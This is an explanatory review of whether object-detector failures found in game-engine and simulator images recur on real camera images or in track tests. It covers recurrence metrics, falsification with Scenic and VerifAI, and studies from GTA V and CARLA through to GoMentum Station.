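# Do detector failures found in game-engine imagery recur on real camera images?

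## What it means for a simulated failure to recur, and how to measure it

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and draws a labelled box around each object it finds, such as a car or a pedestrian. Automated vehicles use detectors to identify road users in camera images, and a vehicle may not brake for a car that its detector misses. Dangerous scenes are rare on real roads and expensive to stage, so engineers also test detectors on computer-rendered images, often made with a video game's real-time 3D engine. These tests reveal many failures, but a miss in a rendered scene may reflect a weakness that camera images would also expose, or it may come from the synthetic image alone. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) investigate this question in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*.

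A large body of related research concerns training detectors on synthetic images. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) uses "synthetic-to-real gap" to mean the loss of performance on real images after such training. Testing raises a different problem, because the detector may have been trained entirely on real photographs, with rendered images used only to look for its faults.

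### How a tester scores a miss

For each object it reports, a detector outputs a class label, four numbers that define a box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester compares each box with a ground-truth box, which marks where the object really is. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. A predicted box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 pixels with the true box, and together they cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 40 pixels lowers it to 0.43. If the threshold is 0.5, a common choice, only the first box counts as a detection.

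The tester also sets a minimum confidence and discards the boxes below it. The detector misses an object if no remaining box of the right class overlaps it enough. Misses therefore depend partly on the confidence and overlap thresholds, and a fair comparison must use the same thresholds for rendered and real images. Even then, if the minimum confidence is 0.5, an object whose confidence falls from 0.52 in the rendering to 0.48 in the photograph changes from detected to missed, although the difference is trivial. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, recommends that benchmarks separate routine cases from those near an acceptance boundary.

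Published scores usually reduce all this to mean average precision (mAP), which summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false detections across confidence thresholds. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), for instance, reports mAP@0.5, which accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and mAP@0.5:0.95, which averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Some testers use distance instead of overlap. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compare 3D object detections on real and rendered images using a distance threshold of 2 metres.

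### Game engines, falsification and Scenic

A game engine stores the position and shape of every object before drawing the scene, so it can supply exact ground-truth boxes without human annotators. The tester also controls what the scene contains. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) name both advantages in *Scenic*, but their control was limited in the game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), where they could change a car's colour but not its shape. CARLA, a simulator built for driving research, is the most common in the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, appearing in 45 of them.

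With exact labels, a computer can search for failures automatically. Falsification is an automated search through a space of scenes for cases that violate a stated requirement, and *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes it as a main function of the testing tool VerifAI. The engineer writes a requirement, for example that the detector finds every car within 30 metres. The tool samples a scene, runs the system on it and checks the result against the requirement. Some samplers then use the result to choose the next scene. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a robot vacuum that had to clean at least a third of a furnished room within five minutes. The test varied the number of toys on the floor, with 25 simulated runs for each number. With 16 toys, 44% of the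 runs broke the requirement.

A guided search looks for failures regardless of their cause. If the engine renders one car model in a way that makes the detector fail, the sampler will tend to return to that model. The resulting list may then contain a larger share of renderer artifacts (failures that disappear on real images of the same scene) than a random sample of simulated failures would.

The scenes themselves often come from Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced and tried out on a car detector with GTA V images. A complete program can have three lines:

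```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads a library for GTA V, which includes a map of the roads and a definition of a car. The second creates the car that carries the camera, which Scenic calls `ego`, and the third creates another car for the camera to see. Neither line gives a position, so by default each car is placed at a random point on a road, facing in the direction of traffic, and every run gives a different scene. Writing `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` on the last line would put the second car 20 to 40 metres ahead. Since version 3.0, Scenic also requires `new` before `Car`. Scenic is still in use. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, builds on it and notes that Scenic works with CARLA and can test one component or an entire driving system.

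A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. An engineer who finds a failure can describe it as one exact arrangement of cars or as a family of arrangements, and this choice affects which real images count as showing the same failure.

### Four outcomes, and the rates they give

Recurrence can be measured by running the same system, with the same thresholds, on a set of cases that each have a rendered version and a real counterpart. The counterpart may be a photograph of the same scene from the same viewpoint, a photograph that fits the same description, or a physical re-enactment. Each case falls into one of four cells, and the letters below stand for the number of cases in each cell.

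| | Fails on the real counterpart | Passes on the real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | *a*: the failure recurs | *b*: false alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | *c*: false confidence | *d*: no failure |

The names "false alarm" and "false confidence" come from Lambertenghi and colleagues. A false alarm leads engineers to pursue a flaw in the simulator, and false confidence leaves a real failure undiscovered. They call for benchmarks that report all four counts. Only 8 of the 235 studies they reviewed report a pass/fail or disengagement rate.

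With *n* for the total number of cases, the counts give these rates:

- The **recurrence rate** is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of simulated failures for which the system also fails on the real counterpart.
- The **base rate** is how often the system fails on comparable real images that nobody chose for their simulated failures. If the table holds such a sample, it is (*a* + *c*) / *n*.
- The **lift** is the recurrence rate divided by the base rate. A lift of 1 means that a simulated failure predicts nothing.
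- The **share found** is *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real failures that simulation would have revealed.

Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 paired objects in the rendered images and 100 in the real ones. If only 10 objects are missed in both, the recurrence rate is 10%. The base rate is also 10%, so the lift is 1, and the simulated misses predict real ones no better than picking objects at random. If 60 objects are missed in both, the recurrence rate is 60% and the lift is 6. In both cases the detector finds 90% of the objects in each domain, so equal average scores do not show that failures recur. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about image segmentation, where errors of different kinds can add up to the same overall score.

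| Pattern of misses among 1,000 objects | Both | Rendered only | Real only | Neither | Recurrence rate | Share found | Lift | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap by chance | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Strong overlap | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 60% | 60% | 6 | 0.56 |
| Renderings harder than reality | 100 | 200 | 0 | 700 | 33% | 100% | 3.3 | 0.41 |
| Renderings easier than reality | 100 | 0 | 200 | 700 | 100% | 33% | 3.3 | 0.41 |

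Simple agreement between the two domains is a poor substitute for these rates. Even when failures overlap only by chance, the verdicts agree on 82% of the objects, because the detector finds most objects in both domains. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the chance agreement between two observers with accuracies *p* and *q* as *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which reaches 0.905 when both are 95% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies to the errors of neural networks and people, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the difference by its largest possible value. Kappa separates chance overlap from strong overlap well, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it still depends on the two accuracies. Neither kappa nor lift shows the direction of a disagreement, and each has the same value for the last two patterns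 in the table. Yet when renderings are harder than reality, two in three simulated failures do not recur on real images, and when renderings are easier, simulation misses two in three real failures. A study therefore needs to report both the recurrence rate and the share found.

The base rate must come from comparable objects, because otherwise the lift can simply reflect that some objects are harder to detect than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 objects are distant cars, and in each domain the detector misses 90 of them and 10 of the 800 nearer objects. If the misses within each group overlap only by chance, about 41 objects will be missed in both domains, nearly all of them distant cars. That gives a recurrence rate of 41% and a lift of about 4, but this shows only that distant cars are hard to detect. Against the 45% base rate for distant cars alone, the lift falls to 1.

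Small samples and missing counterparts can also distort the rates. If 6 of 10 simulated failures recur, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%; with 60 of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares simulated and physical tests of software agents that control household devices, reports such an interval for every rate. It also records a case as "abstain" when the physical evidence is missing, so that the case is not counted as agreement. A detector study would do the same for a failing scene when nobody can find or stage a real counterpart. These may well be the strangest scenes, in which case dropping them without a count would raise the recurrence rate.

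Real counterparts are expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. One is to check whether the images look realistic, but image quality does not guarantee accurate behavior. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models that generate driving video, and the one with better image quality followed the vehicle's commanded actions less well. The highest level of the paper's proposed standard requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Another approach is to repeat the test in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as "valid" if it occurs in all three of the simulators it uses. This can filter out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but simulators can also miss the same failures. Zhan and colleagues found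 that their second simulator never disagreed with the first on any case that both covered, while physical measurements exposed failures that both had missed. Their evidence concerns smart lights, so it does not show how common the problem is among rendered driving scenes.

### The same object, the same kind of scene, the same vehicle

People who say that simulated failures "transfer" may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of study.

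In the narrowest sense, a simulated failure recurs when the detector misses the same object in both the synthetic and the real image. Testing this requires a real and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same viewpoint. Lindström and colleagues come close with a measure they call detection agreement. They score the detections on rendered images using the detections on real images as ground truth, then swap the roles and average the two results. A high value means that the detector responds similarly to both versions, including in its mistakes.

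A broader claim is that the same type of scene is hard in both domains, meaning that the failure rate rises under the same conditions, even if the detector misses different objects. Researchers can test this without exact pairs by collecting real photographs that fit a failing scenario program, as Kim and colleagues propose, or by varying one condition in both domains and comparing the effects. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) used the second method. It covered varying amounts of one real car by pasting another over it, and compared the effect on a vision model's score with the effect in synthetic images. The average rank correlation was 0.91, so hiding different amounts of the car affected the score in much the same order in both domains. This is useful to an engineer deciding what training data to collect, but it doesn't show whether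 the model would fail on the same individual cars.

The third claim, about the whole vehicle, is that a drive that ends unsafely in simulation would also end unsafely on a road. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* that a driving system typically passes the output of its perception module to planning and control. Missing a car in one frame may do no harm if the detector finds it in the next, and a correct detection may still come too late to prevent a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that agreement between components does not establish agreement between systems, because timing, correlated errors and feedback also affect the outcome. A fixed set of photographs cannot show how braking or steering would have changed the next image. Testing this claim therefore requires physical runs, such as the track test of the Apollo driving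 system that Fremont and colleagues mention, or experiments with smaller robots.

One robot experiment gives counts for all four combinations of simulated and real outcomes. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), from a group at Mondragon University, tests a small rover whose neural network turns camera images directly into speed and turning commands. The researchers searched for small patches of noise in the camera input that would drive the rover off its track. They tried 60 noise patterns on the physical robot, once each, and compared each outcome with two simulated runs. Of the 120 comparisons, 58 ended in failure in both settings, 3 only in simulation, 28 only in reality and 31 in neither. The recurrence rate is therefore 95% (58/61), and the share of real failures found in simulation is 67% (58/86).

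The same counts give a base rate of 72% and a lift of only 1.3. Lift can't go far above 1 when a system fails this often, so even perfect recurrence would have given only 1.4. The base rate also depends on how the researchers picked their cases. They chose half of the 60 patterns because those had caused failures in simulation. In the median run of their search, about 70% of the patterns caused failures in simulation, and with that mix the base rate would be about 81% and the lift about 1.2. The lift would be far higher if it were measured against ordinary driving without noise, where the rover had to complete its laps before testing could continue.

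The 28 real-only failures are harder to dismiss because they make up nearly half of the comparisons that looked safe in simulation, although some of the difference may come from the physical track's tighter turns. The experiment is indirect evidence about camera detectors, since the rover has no separate detector and the same noise patterns disturbed its input in both settings. When a detector fails because of how a game engine draws a car, the same cause may not be present in a photograph.

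## What the game-engine studies tested, and on which images

The best-known searches for detector failures in GTA V used detectors that were also trained on GTA V images, and the failures were not checked against photographs. A recent test in CARLA used detectors trained on photographs, which creates a different problem. The meaning of a reported failure depends on the detector, its training images, its test images and whether anyone looked for the same failure in photographs.

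### Trained and tested in GTA V

In the original Scenic paper, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a small 2016 detector designed for driving. They trained one version on 4,000 GTA V images generated with Scenic and tested it on other GTA V images. Precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a car, was 85.7% on sunny days and 72.8% on rainy nights. Recall, the share of cars that the detector finds, barely changed (94.3% and 92.8%). Rain and darkness therefore mostly added false boxes. The authors suspect that the training set contained too few images of rainy nights.

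They also analysed a single failure, an image in which the detector saw one car as three. They held most of the scene fixed, varied a few features at a time and rendered 150 images of each variant. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%. Later variants suggested that the viewing angle and closeness to the camera also contributed. When they replaced a tenth of the training images with images of close-up cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%. The failure was therefore at least partly due to a gap in the training set, which a detector trained on other images may not have.

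Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, turned failures into rules. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 GTA V images and wrote Scenic programs for four awkward traffic scenes. Their measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + false boxes + missed cars)

The study counted an image as correct if its F1 score exceeded 0.8, so an "incorrect" image does not always contain a missed car. One false box fails a one-car image even if the detector finds the car (F1 = 0.67). An image of four cars passes even if the detector misses one (F1 = 0.86).

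For each scene, the researchers used 950 images to find short conditions associated with failure, such as a car model or a distance. They added each condition to the Scenic program and rendered 500 new images. In one scene, a car juts out over a striped traffic island. The detector failed on 34.7% of the original images of this scene, but on 87.2% of the new ones when a condition limited the car to one model, to within 8.84 metres of the camera and to one part of the map. The condition predicted failures on images that had not been used to find it, but those images also came from GTA V.

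### Cars pasted onto roads

In most of the earlier tests by Dreossi and colleagues, their software pasted pictures of cars onto pictures of roads instead of using a game engine to draw the scene. It scaled each car to fit the perspective and adjusted properties such as brightness and contrast.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 of these composites and tested it on 750 more, where precision and recall both exceeded 98%. Random sampling then found 103 failures in 10,000 attempts, and a search guided by the features of earlier failures found 329. The researchers used only synthetic images so that the training images, test images and failures would all come from the same source, and left real road images to future work.

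One of their conclusions is that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. They base this on a combination of this kind appearing 13 times among 500 failures. We can't tell from that count whether the combination is unusually hard unless we also know how often it appears among all the composites.

A year earlier, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, 2017) ran SqueezeDet and another detector, YOLO, on 1,000 composite images of a Honda Civic on a country road. They found "blind spots", areas of the road where a detector did badly. SqueezeDet's were towards the right and YOLO's were on the far left. The paper does not state what either detector was trained on, so the detectors could have done badly in these areas even on the kind of images they were trained on, or only because the composites were unfamiliar.

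In the first of two tests in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia gave 1,000 composite images to AlexNet and Inception-v3. The training images are clear for this test, since both networks were trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Both are image classifiers, which name what is in a picture without drawing boxes. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, and the authors suggest that it had seen too few such cars in training. They fed some of the misclassified pictures into a simulated emergency braking system, and the simulated vehicle crashed.

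Their second test did use a game engine, Unity. They trained a small classifier to recognise cows and let it trigger the brakes of a car in a Unity driving simulator. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the strength of red in the image, then ran simulations with images the classifier got wrong. In most of these runs, the car hit the cow. The paper describes the training data only as road images, so it is unclear whether the classifier learned from rendered scenes or photographs.

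### Trained on photographs, tested in CARLA

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, tested five newer detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. All were trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. In CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while the researchers varied the weather, the sun's position and the objects hiding the sign. The first set of tests covered 972 combinations.

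The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed to stop. In clear weather, they passed easily when nothing blocked the sign, but when a parked ambulance hid part of it, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and did not rise above 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres.

The researchers also recorded camera images from a real vehicle. They report that perception got worse in the way they expected from the simulations, and describe this check as limited and qualitative. The check supports the general trend but does not measure how often the simulated failures recur on real images.

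| Study | Network | Training images | Test images | Real photographs used to check a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017, first test | AlexNet, Inception-v3 (classifiers) | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 composites | No |
| Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017, second test | Small cow classifier | 800 road images, origin not stated | Unity driving simulator | No |
| Dreossi and colleagues, 2017 | SqueezeDet, YOLO | Not stated | 1,000 composites | No |
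| Dreossi and colleagues, 2018 | SqueezeDet | 1,500 composites, plus failures in later rounds | Composites | No |
| Fremont and colleagues (Scenic) | SqueezeDet | GTA V, 1,000 to 5,000 images depending on the experiment | GTA V | No |
| Kim and colleagues, 2019 | SqueezeDet | 10,000 GTA V images | GTA V | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues | YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR, two versions of DETR | COCO photographs | CARLA | Limited, qualitative check with a vehicle camera |

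*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) has one experiment in CARLA, with rain, fog and night scenes, and a separate one on real images, with 250 test photographs for each kind of bad weather. The photographs can show how well a detector performs in real fog, but they do not match the CARLA scenes in which a detector failed, so the study does not use them to check its simulated failures.

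### Why the training images matter

When a detector trained on GTA V images fails on a GTA V image, unfamiliar rendering is unlikely to be the cause. The failure is a real weakness of that detector within the game. But an automated vehicle would normally use a detector trained on photographs. The studies above repeatedly traced failures to gaps in a particular training set, and a training set of photographs will have different gaps.

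A detector trained on photographs is closer to what a vehicle would use, but if it fails on a rendered image, the cause may be the scene or the unfamiliar look of the picture. The failure alone does not show that the detector would fail on a camera image.

Comparisons within the simulator can help show whether the rendering caused a failure. Vassilev and colleagues' detectors recognised CARLA's stop sign when nothing hid it, so the rendering alone did not prevent recognition. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia took one of their simulated crashes and moved the pasted car from the middle of the road to the side, keeping the speed and distance the same. The classifier then recognised the car, and the vehicle avoided it.

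These comparisons still can't rule out failures caused by rendering and occlusion together. Suppose rendering lowers a detector's confidence by 0.2 in every scene, and the threshold is 0.5. A fully visible sign scores 0.9 in a photograph and 0.7 in the rendering, so the detector finds it in both. A partly hidden sign scores 0.6 in the photograph and 0.4 in the rendering, so the detector misses it only in the rendering. The simulator correctly shows that hiding part of the sign makes it harder to detect, but the failure would not recur in the photograph.

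Another option is to compare several detectors. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen tested ready-made detectors on car images made by generative AI models rather than a game engine. For one combination of car type, angle, size and background, a Faster R-CNN detector was wrong on every image, most often reporting an airplane, while a large YOLOv5 model made no errors. They argue that errors concentrated in one detector do not come from the image generation. The YOLOv5 result does show that the images contain a recognisable car, but Faster R-CNN could still be reacting to some trace of the generator that does not affect YOLOv5. Only a test on a photograph of a similar car could show whether it is.

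### The case for failures of geometry

The best argument for the game-engine studies is that some failures may depend little on how the engine draws a scene. If one car hides half of another, the detector can use only the visible half, whether the image comes from GTA V or a real camera. Many detectors also delete any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class, to avoid reporting one object twice. This step uses only the boxes and their scores, so it can remove the box of a partly hidden car in either kind of image.

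Fremont and colleagues provide the clearest supporting numbers. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,000 GTA V images of two cars, with no restriction on how the cars were arranged, then tested it on ordinary two-car scenes and on scenes where one car partly hid the other. Recall, the share of cars detected, was 95.7% on the ordinary scenes and 82.1% on the overlapping ones. Recall on the overlapping scenes rose to 89.7% when such scenes made up 20% of the training set, but only to 90.1% at 30%, so some of the difficulty may lie in the overlap itself.

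The stop sign behind the ambulance also makes it more plausible that detectors have a general weakness with partly hidden objects. Partial hiding caused trouble in both the GTA V and CARLA studies. Unfamiliar rendering is unlikely to explain the GTA V result, and training on game images cannot explain the CARLA result. However, the two studies differ in their objects, detectors and definitions of failure.

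In a scene designed around geometry, the detector can still fail for other reasons. In one scene from Kim and colleagues' 2019 study, a car cuts into the camera car's lane while an oncoming car strays over the centre line. The most effective failure rule for that scene specified only car models and colours, and it raised the failure rate from 10.4% to 57.3%. In their scene with one car hiding another, GTA V added unrequested pedestrians, which the detector often labelled as cars.

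The results on composite images are also inconclusive. When Dreossi and colleagues (2018) analyzed what the failures on these images had in common, the car's sideways position received the largest weight, ahead of brightness and contrast. But from these weights they conclude in one passage that the detector is sensitive to position, and in another that changes to the image matter more.

A proper test of the geometric argument would take a detector trained on photographs and run it on rendered and real images in which the hidden share of the car ranges from none to most of it. The cars' distance and size in the image would have to match across the two sets. If geometry is the main cause, the miss rate should rise at a similar pace in both sets as more of the car is hidden. It should also change little when the cars' arrangement stays fixed and their textures, the lighting or the renderer change.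 The earlier experiment in which researchers pasted one car over another is a step in this direction, but it measured a model's score rather than missed objects.

To show that individual failures recur, a study would also need real images that match the failing scenes, perhaps found with the dataset search that Kim and colleagues later proposed. The detector would have to miss the cars in those images more often than other real cars hidden to the same degree. Otherwise, the simulation correctly shows that overlap makes cars hard to detect, but its list of failing scenes provides no further information.

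## Simulated test cases replayed on a test track

Engineers can check a simulated failure without a matching photograph by staging the same scene with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. They used Scenic and VerifAI to find unsafe drives in simulation, then repeated some of them with a full-size automated car and a pedestrian dummy. They tested the whole vehicle, not the detector alone.

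### From 1,294 simulated crossings to 23 real ones

The researchers drove around part of the site recording camera images and LiDAR scans, which measure distances with laser pulses. They turned the scans into a 3D model, covered it with textures from the images and loaded it into LGSVL, a driving simulator from LG Electronics. The same driving software, Apollo 3.5, controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

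In the test scene, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program fixed the starting positions and drew three numbers at random: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 seconds).

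The safety requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart throughout. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but 0.95 metres from its side. At the 2.5-metre limit, a pedestrian in front of the car is therefore almost touching it, while a pedestrian beside it is more than a metre away.

VerifAI ran 1,294 cases, and 2% of them (about 26) broke the requirement. Most failures clustered at shorter waits and shorter walks. Others occurred at long waits, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce those. The researchers used plots of the results to pick seven cases: two that failed (F1 and F2), three that passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two that passed and had only passing neighbours (S1 and S2).

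On the track, a motor pulled the dummy across the road on a small platform. The platform could not start itself after a set delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs, which explains the small sample.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
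|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

### How much 5 out of 8 can show

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Only 1 of the 15 runs of the other five cases was unsafe. Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe cases and 93.3% of safe cases had the same outcome on the track, but both percentages count runs, not cases.

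The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs is 24% to 91% for the failing cases and 0.2% to 32% for the others. If the six unsafe runs had been distributed at random among the 23, the probability of five or more falling in the eight runs of F1 and F2 would be less than 1%. These calculations assume independent runs, but runs of the same case are not independent because they share the same timing and dummy path. Counted by case, both failing cases had at least one unsafe run, compared with one of the other five. Chance alone would produce that result one time in seven, and more often if the calculation allowed for F1 and F2 having more runs on average.

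The result also depends slightly on the threshold. One run of F2 broke the requirement by only 6 centimetres, so with a limit of 2.4 metres the count would have been 4 of 8. Both failing cases came from the same cluster, so the 62.5% is not evidence about the failures at long waits.

The 23 runs give a base rate of 26% and a lift of 2.4, but the researchers chose far more failing cases than a random sample would contain. To estimate what share of real failures the simulation would find, we need to know how often an ordinary case that passes in simulation is unsafe on the track. If the rate is 1 in 15, as in these runs, the 2% of cases that fail in simulation would account for only about one in six unsafe runs on the track. If it is 1 in 100, they would account for more than half. Ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to failures, so 1 in 15 is probably too high. The five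 runs of S1 and S2 were all safe, but five runs are too few to establish the rate for ordinary cases.

### A LiDAR test, with one missed pedestrian

The choice of sensor limits what these tests can show about camera detectors more than the sample size does. The car carried three cameras, but Apollo detected obstacles by running a neural network on LiDAR data. A LiDAR scan records the shape of the scene, but not how the pedestrian's clothes or the shadows on the road look. Even perfect agreement between the simulation and the GoMentum tests would therefore not show that a camera detector responds the same way to rendered and real images.

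Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs and assigned a likely cause to each. Only the run that ended in a collision involved a detection failure, with Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo alternated between yielding and going first. The paper gives no causes for the simulated runs, so the collision cannot be counted as a perception failure that recurred. The simulated car in case F1 may have come too close for a different reason.

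A more direct test would be to run a camera detector on the real images from the 23 runs and on simulated images of the same moments, then count the misses in each. The researchers logged all the car's sensor data, and the LGSVL Simulator can produce camera images, so this would need no more track time. It would, however, cover only one dummy at one intersection.

### Chance variation within the simulator

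Track runs of the same case varied widely. In M2, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, such as the hand-triggered dummy. To remove it, the researchers took four track runs with good GPS records, worked out their actual timing and simulated each run five more times with that timing.

They compared the car's trajectories in two ways. The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch in position or timing, so a path that differs by 1 metre at a single point, or runs 1 second late throughout, scores 1. This distance ranged from 5.1 to 10.9 between the track and the new simulations, and averaged between 1.1 and 3.7 among the five simulations of the same run. Dynamic time warping, which averages the mismatch along the path, gave 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation and 0.2 to 0.4 among simulations.

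The gap between simulation and reality is therefore larger than chance variation, but not always by much. For one run of F1, the worst-case distance to the track was only about 1.5 times the distance between simulations. The simulator is deterministic, so the researchers attribute the variation between simulations to Apollo or its connection with the simulator.

This variation can lower the recurrence rate, because VerifAI listed a case as unsafe after a single bad run. Even if the simulator matched reality perfectly, a case that goes wrong in half of its simulated runs would go wrong in only half of its track runs. Before calling the other half false alarms, a tester should rerun the case in simulation and compare its failure rate there with its rate on the track. The paper reports how far apart the new trajectories were, but not how many of them broke the 2.5-metre requirement.

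Errors in simulated physics can also make a simulated drive end differently from the real one, even if the detector finds exactly the same objects in both. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) also used simulation to choose where to test a real vehicle, in this case one performing J-turns. The real vehicle reached 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly, but turning rates carried over only after the researchers adjusted for speed. The simulated body barely rolled even when its accelerometer recorded sharp sideways spikes, which the paper attributes to a suspension model that is probably too stiff.

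### Cameras on a proving ground

Physical tests of camera perception are less common. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, 56 of which concern camera perception. Only 13 of those 56 used a physical camera, and 30 reported no hardware.

Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, built a driving scene on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a camera object detector already in series production for automated driving on the real and simulated video. This design fits the question well because only the source of the video changes. However, the method compares overall performance metrics, which can match even when the detector misses different objects.

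In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested a neural network on a different camera task, marking the part of the image where a car could safely drive. In an indoor hall, they placed a cyclist dummy in front of a parked test car and a soft model of an oncoming car in the other lane. They lit the hall at 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and filled it with fog that cut visibility to 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in the simulator CarMaker, with a virtual camera in the same position.

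Their main measure was the share of truly free pixels that the network marked as free. The difference between simulation and reality was 5.9% by day, 8.6% at night and 335% in fog. According to the paper, the network found no free space in some simulated fog frames, which suggests that the simulated score was lower than the real one. But a score cannot fall by more than 100%, so the researchers may have divided the difference by the simulated score instead of the real one. The simulated score would then be about a quarter of the real one.

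The example frames in the paper give a different picture of the individual objects:

| Condition | Difference in free-space score | Cyclist in the real frame | Cyclist in the simulated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | Found | Missed, though the bicycle was found |
| Night | 8.6% | Found | Missed |
| Fog | 335% | Missed | Missed |

By day and at night, the simulated and real scores nearly agreed, but the detector missed the cyclist only in simulation. In fog, the miss recurred on the track even though the scores were far apart. The daytime simulation also produced a false detection of a vehicle on the kerb. The paper notes that these are single frames and that others may differ. The virtual cyclist also only resembled the dummy used on the track, so its shape may have contributed to the misses. Still, the frames show that a low average error can hide a failure that exists only in simulation.

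A later study by Reway compared real proving-ground drives with laboratory versions, using both camera and radar. The laboratory either sent simulated signals through the air to the real sensors or fed data directly into the electronics. The tests covered day, night and rain, and produced more than two hours of data. Perception usually performed worse in simulation than on the proving ground. This fits the earlier pattern of renderings being harder than reality, so simulated failures would often be false alarms. The gap was smaller when signals passed through the real sensors, which suggests that bypassing the sensor causes some of the difference. Reway concludes that daytime tests may be ready to move into simulation, but tests in bad weather are not.

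The vehicle runs in the stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the researchers used the real-world data both to calibrate their simulated environment and to confirm its results. The data are therefore not a fully independent check on the simulator.

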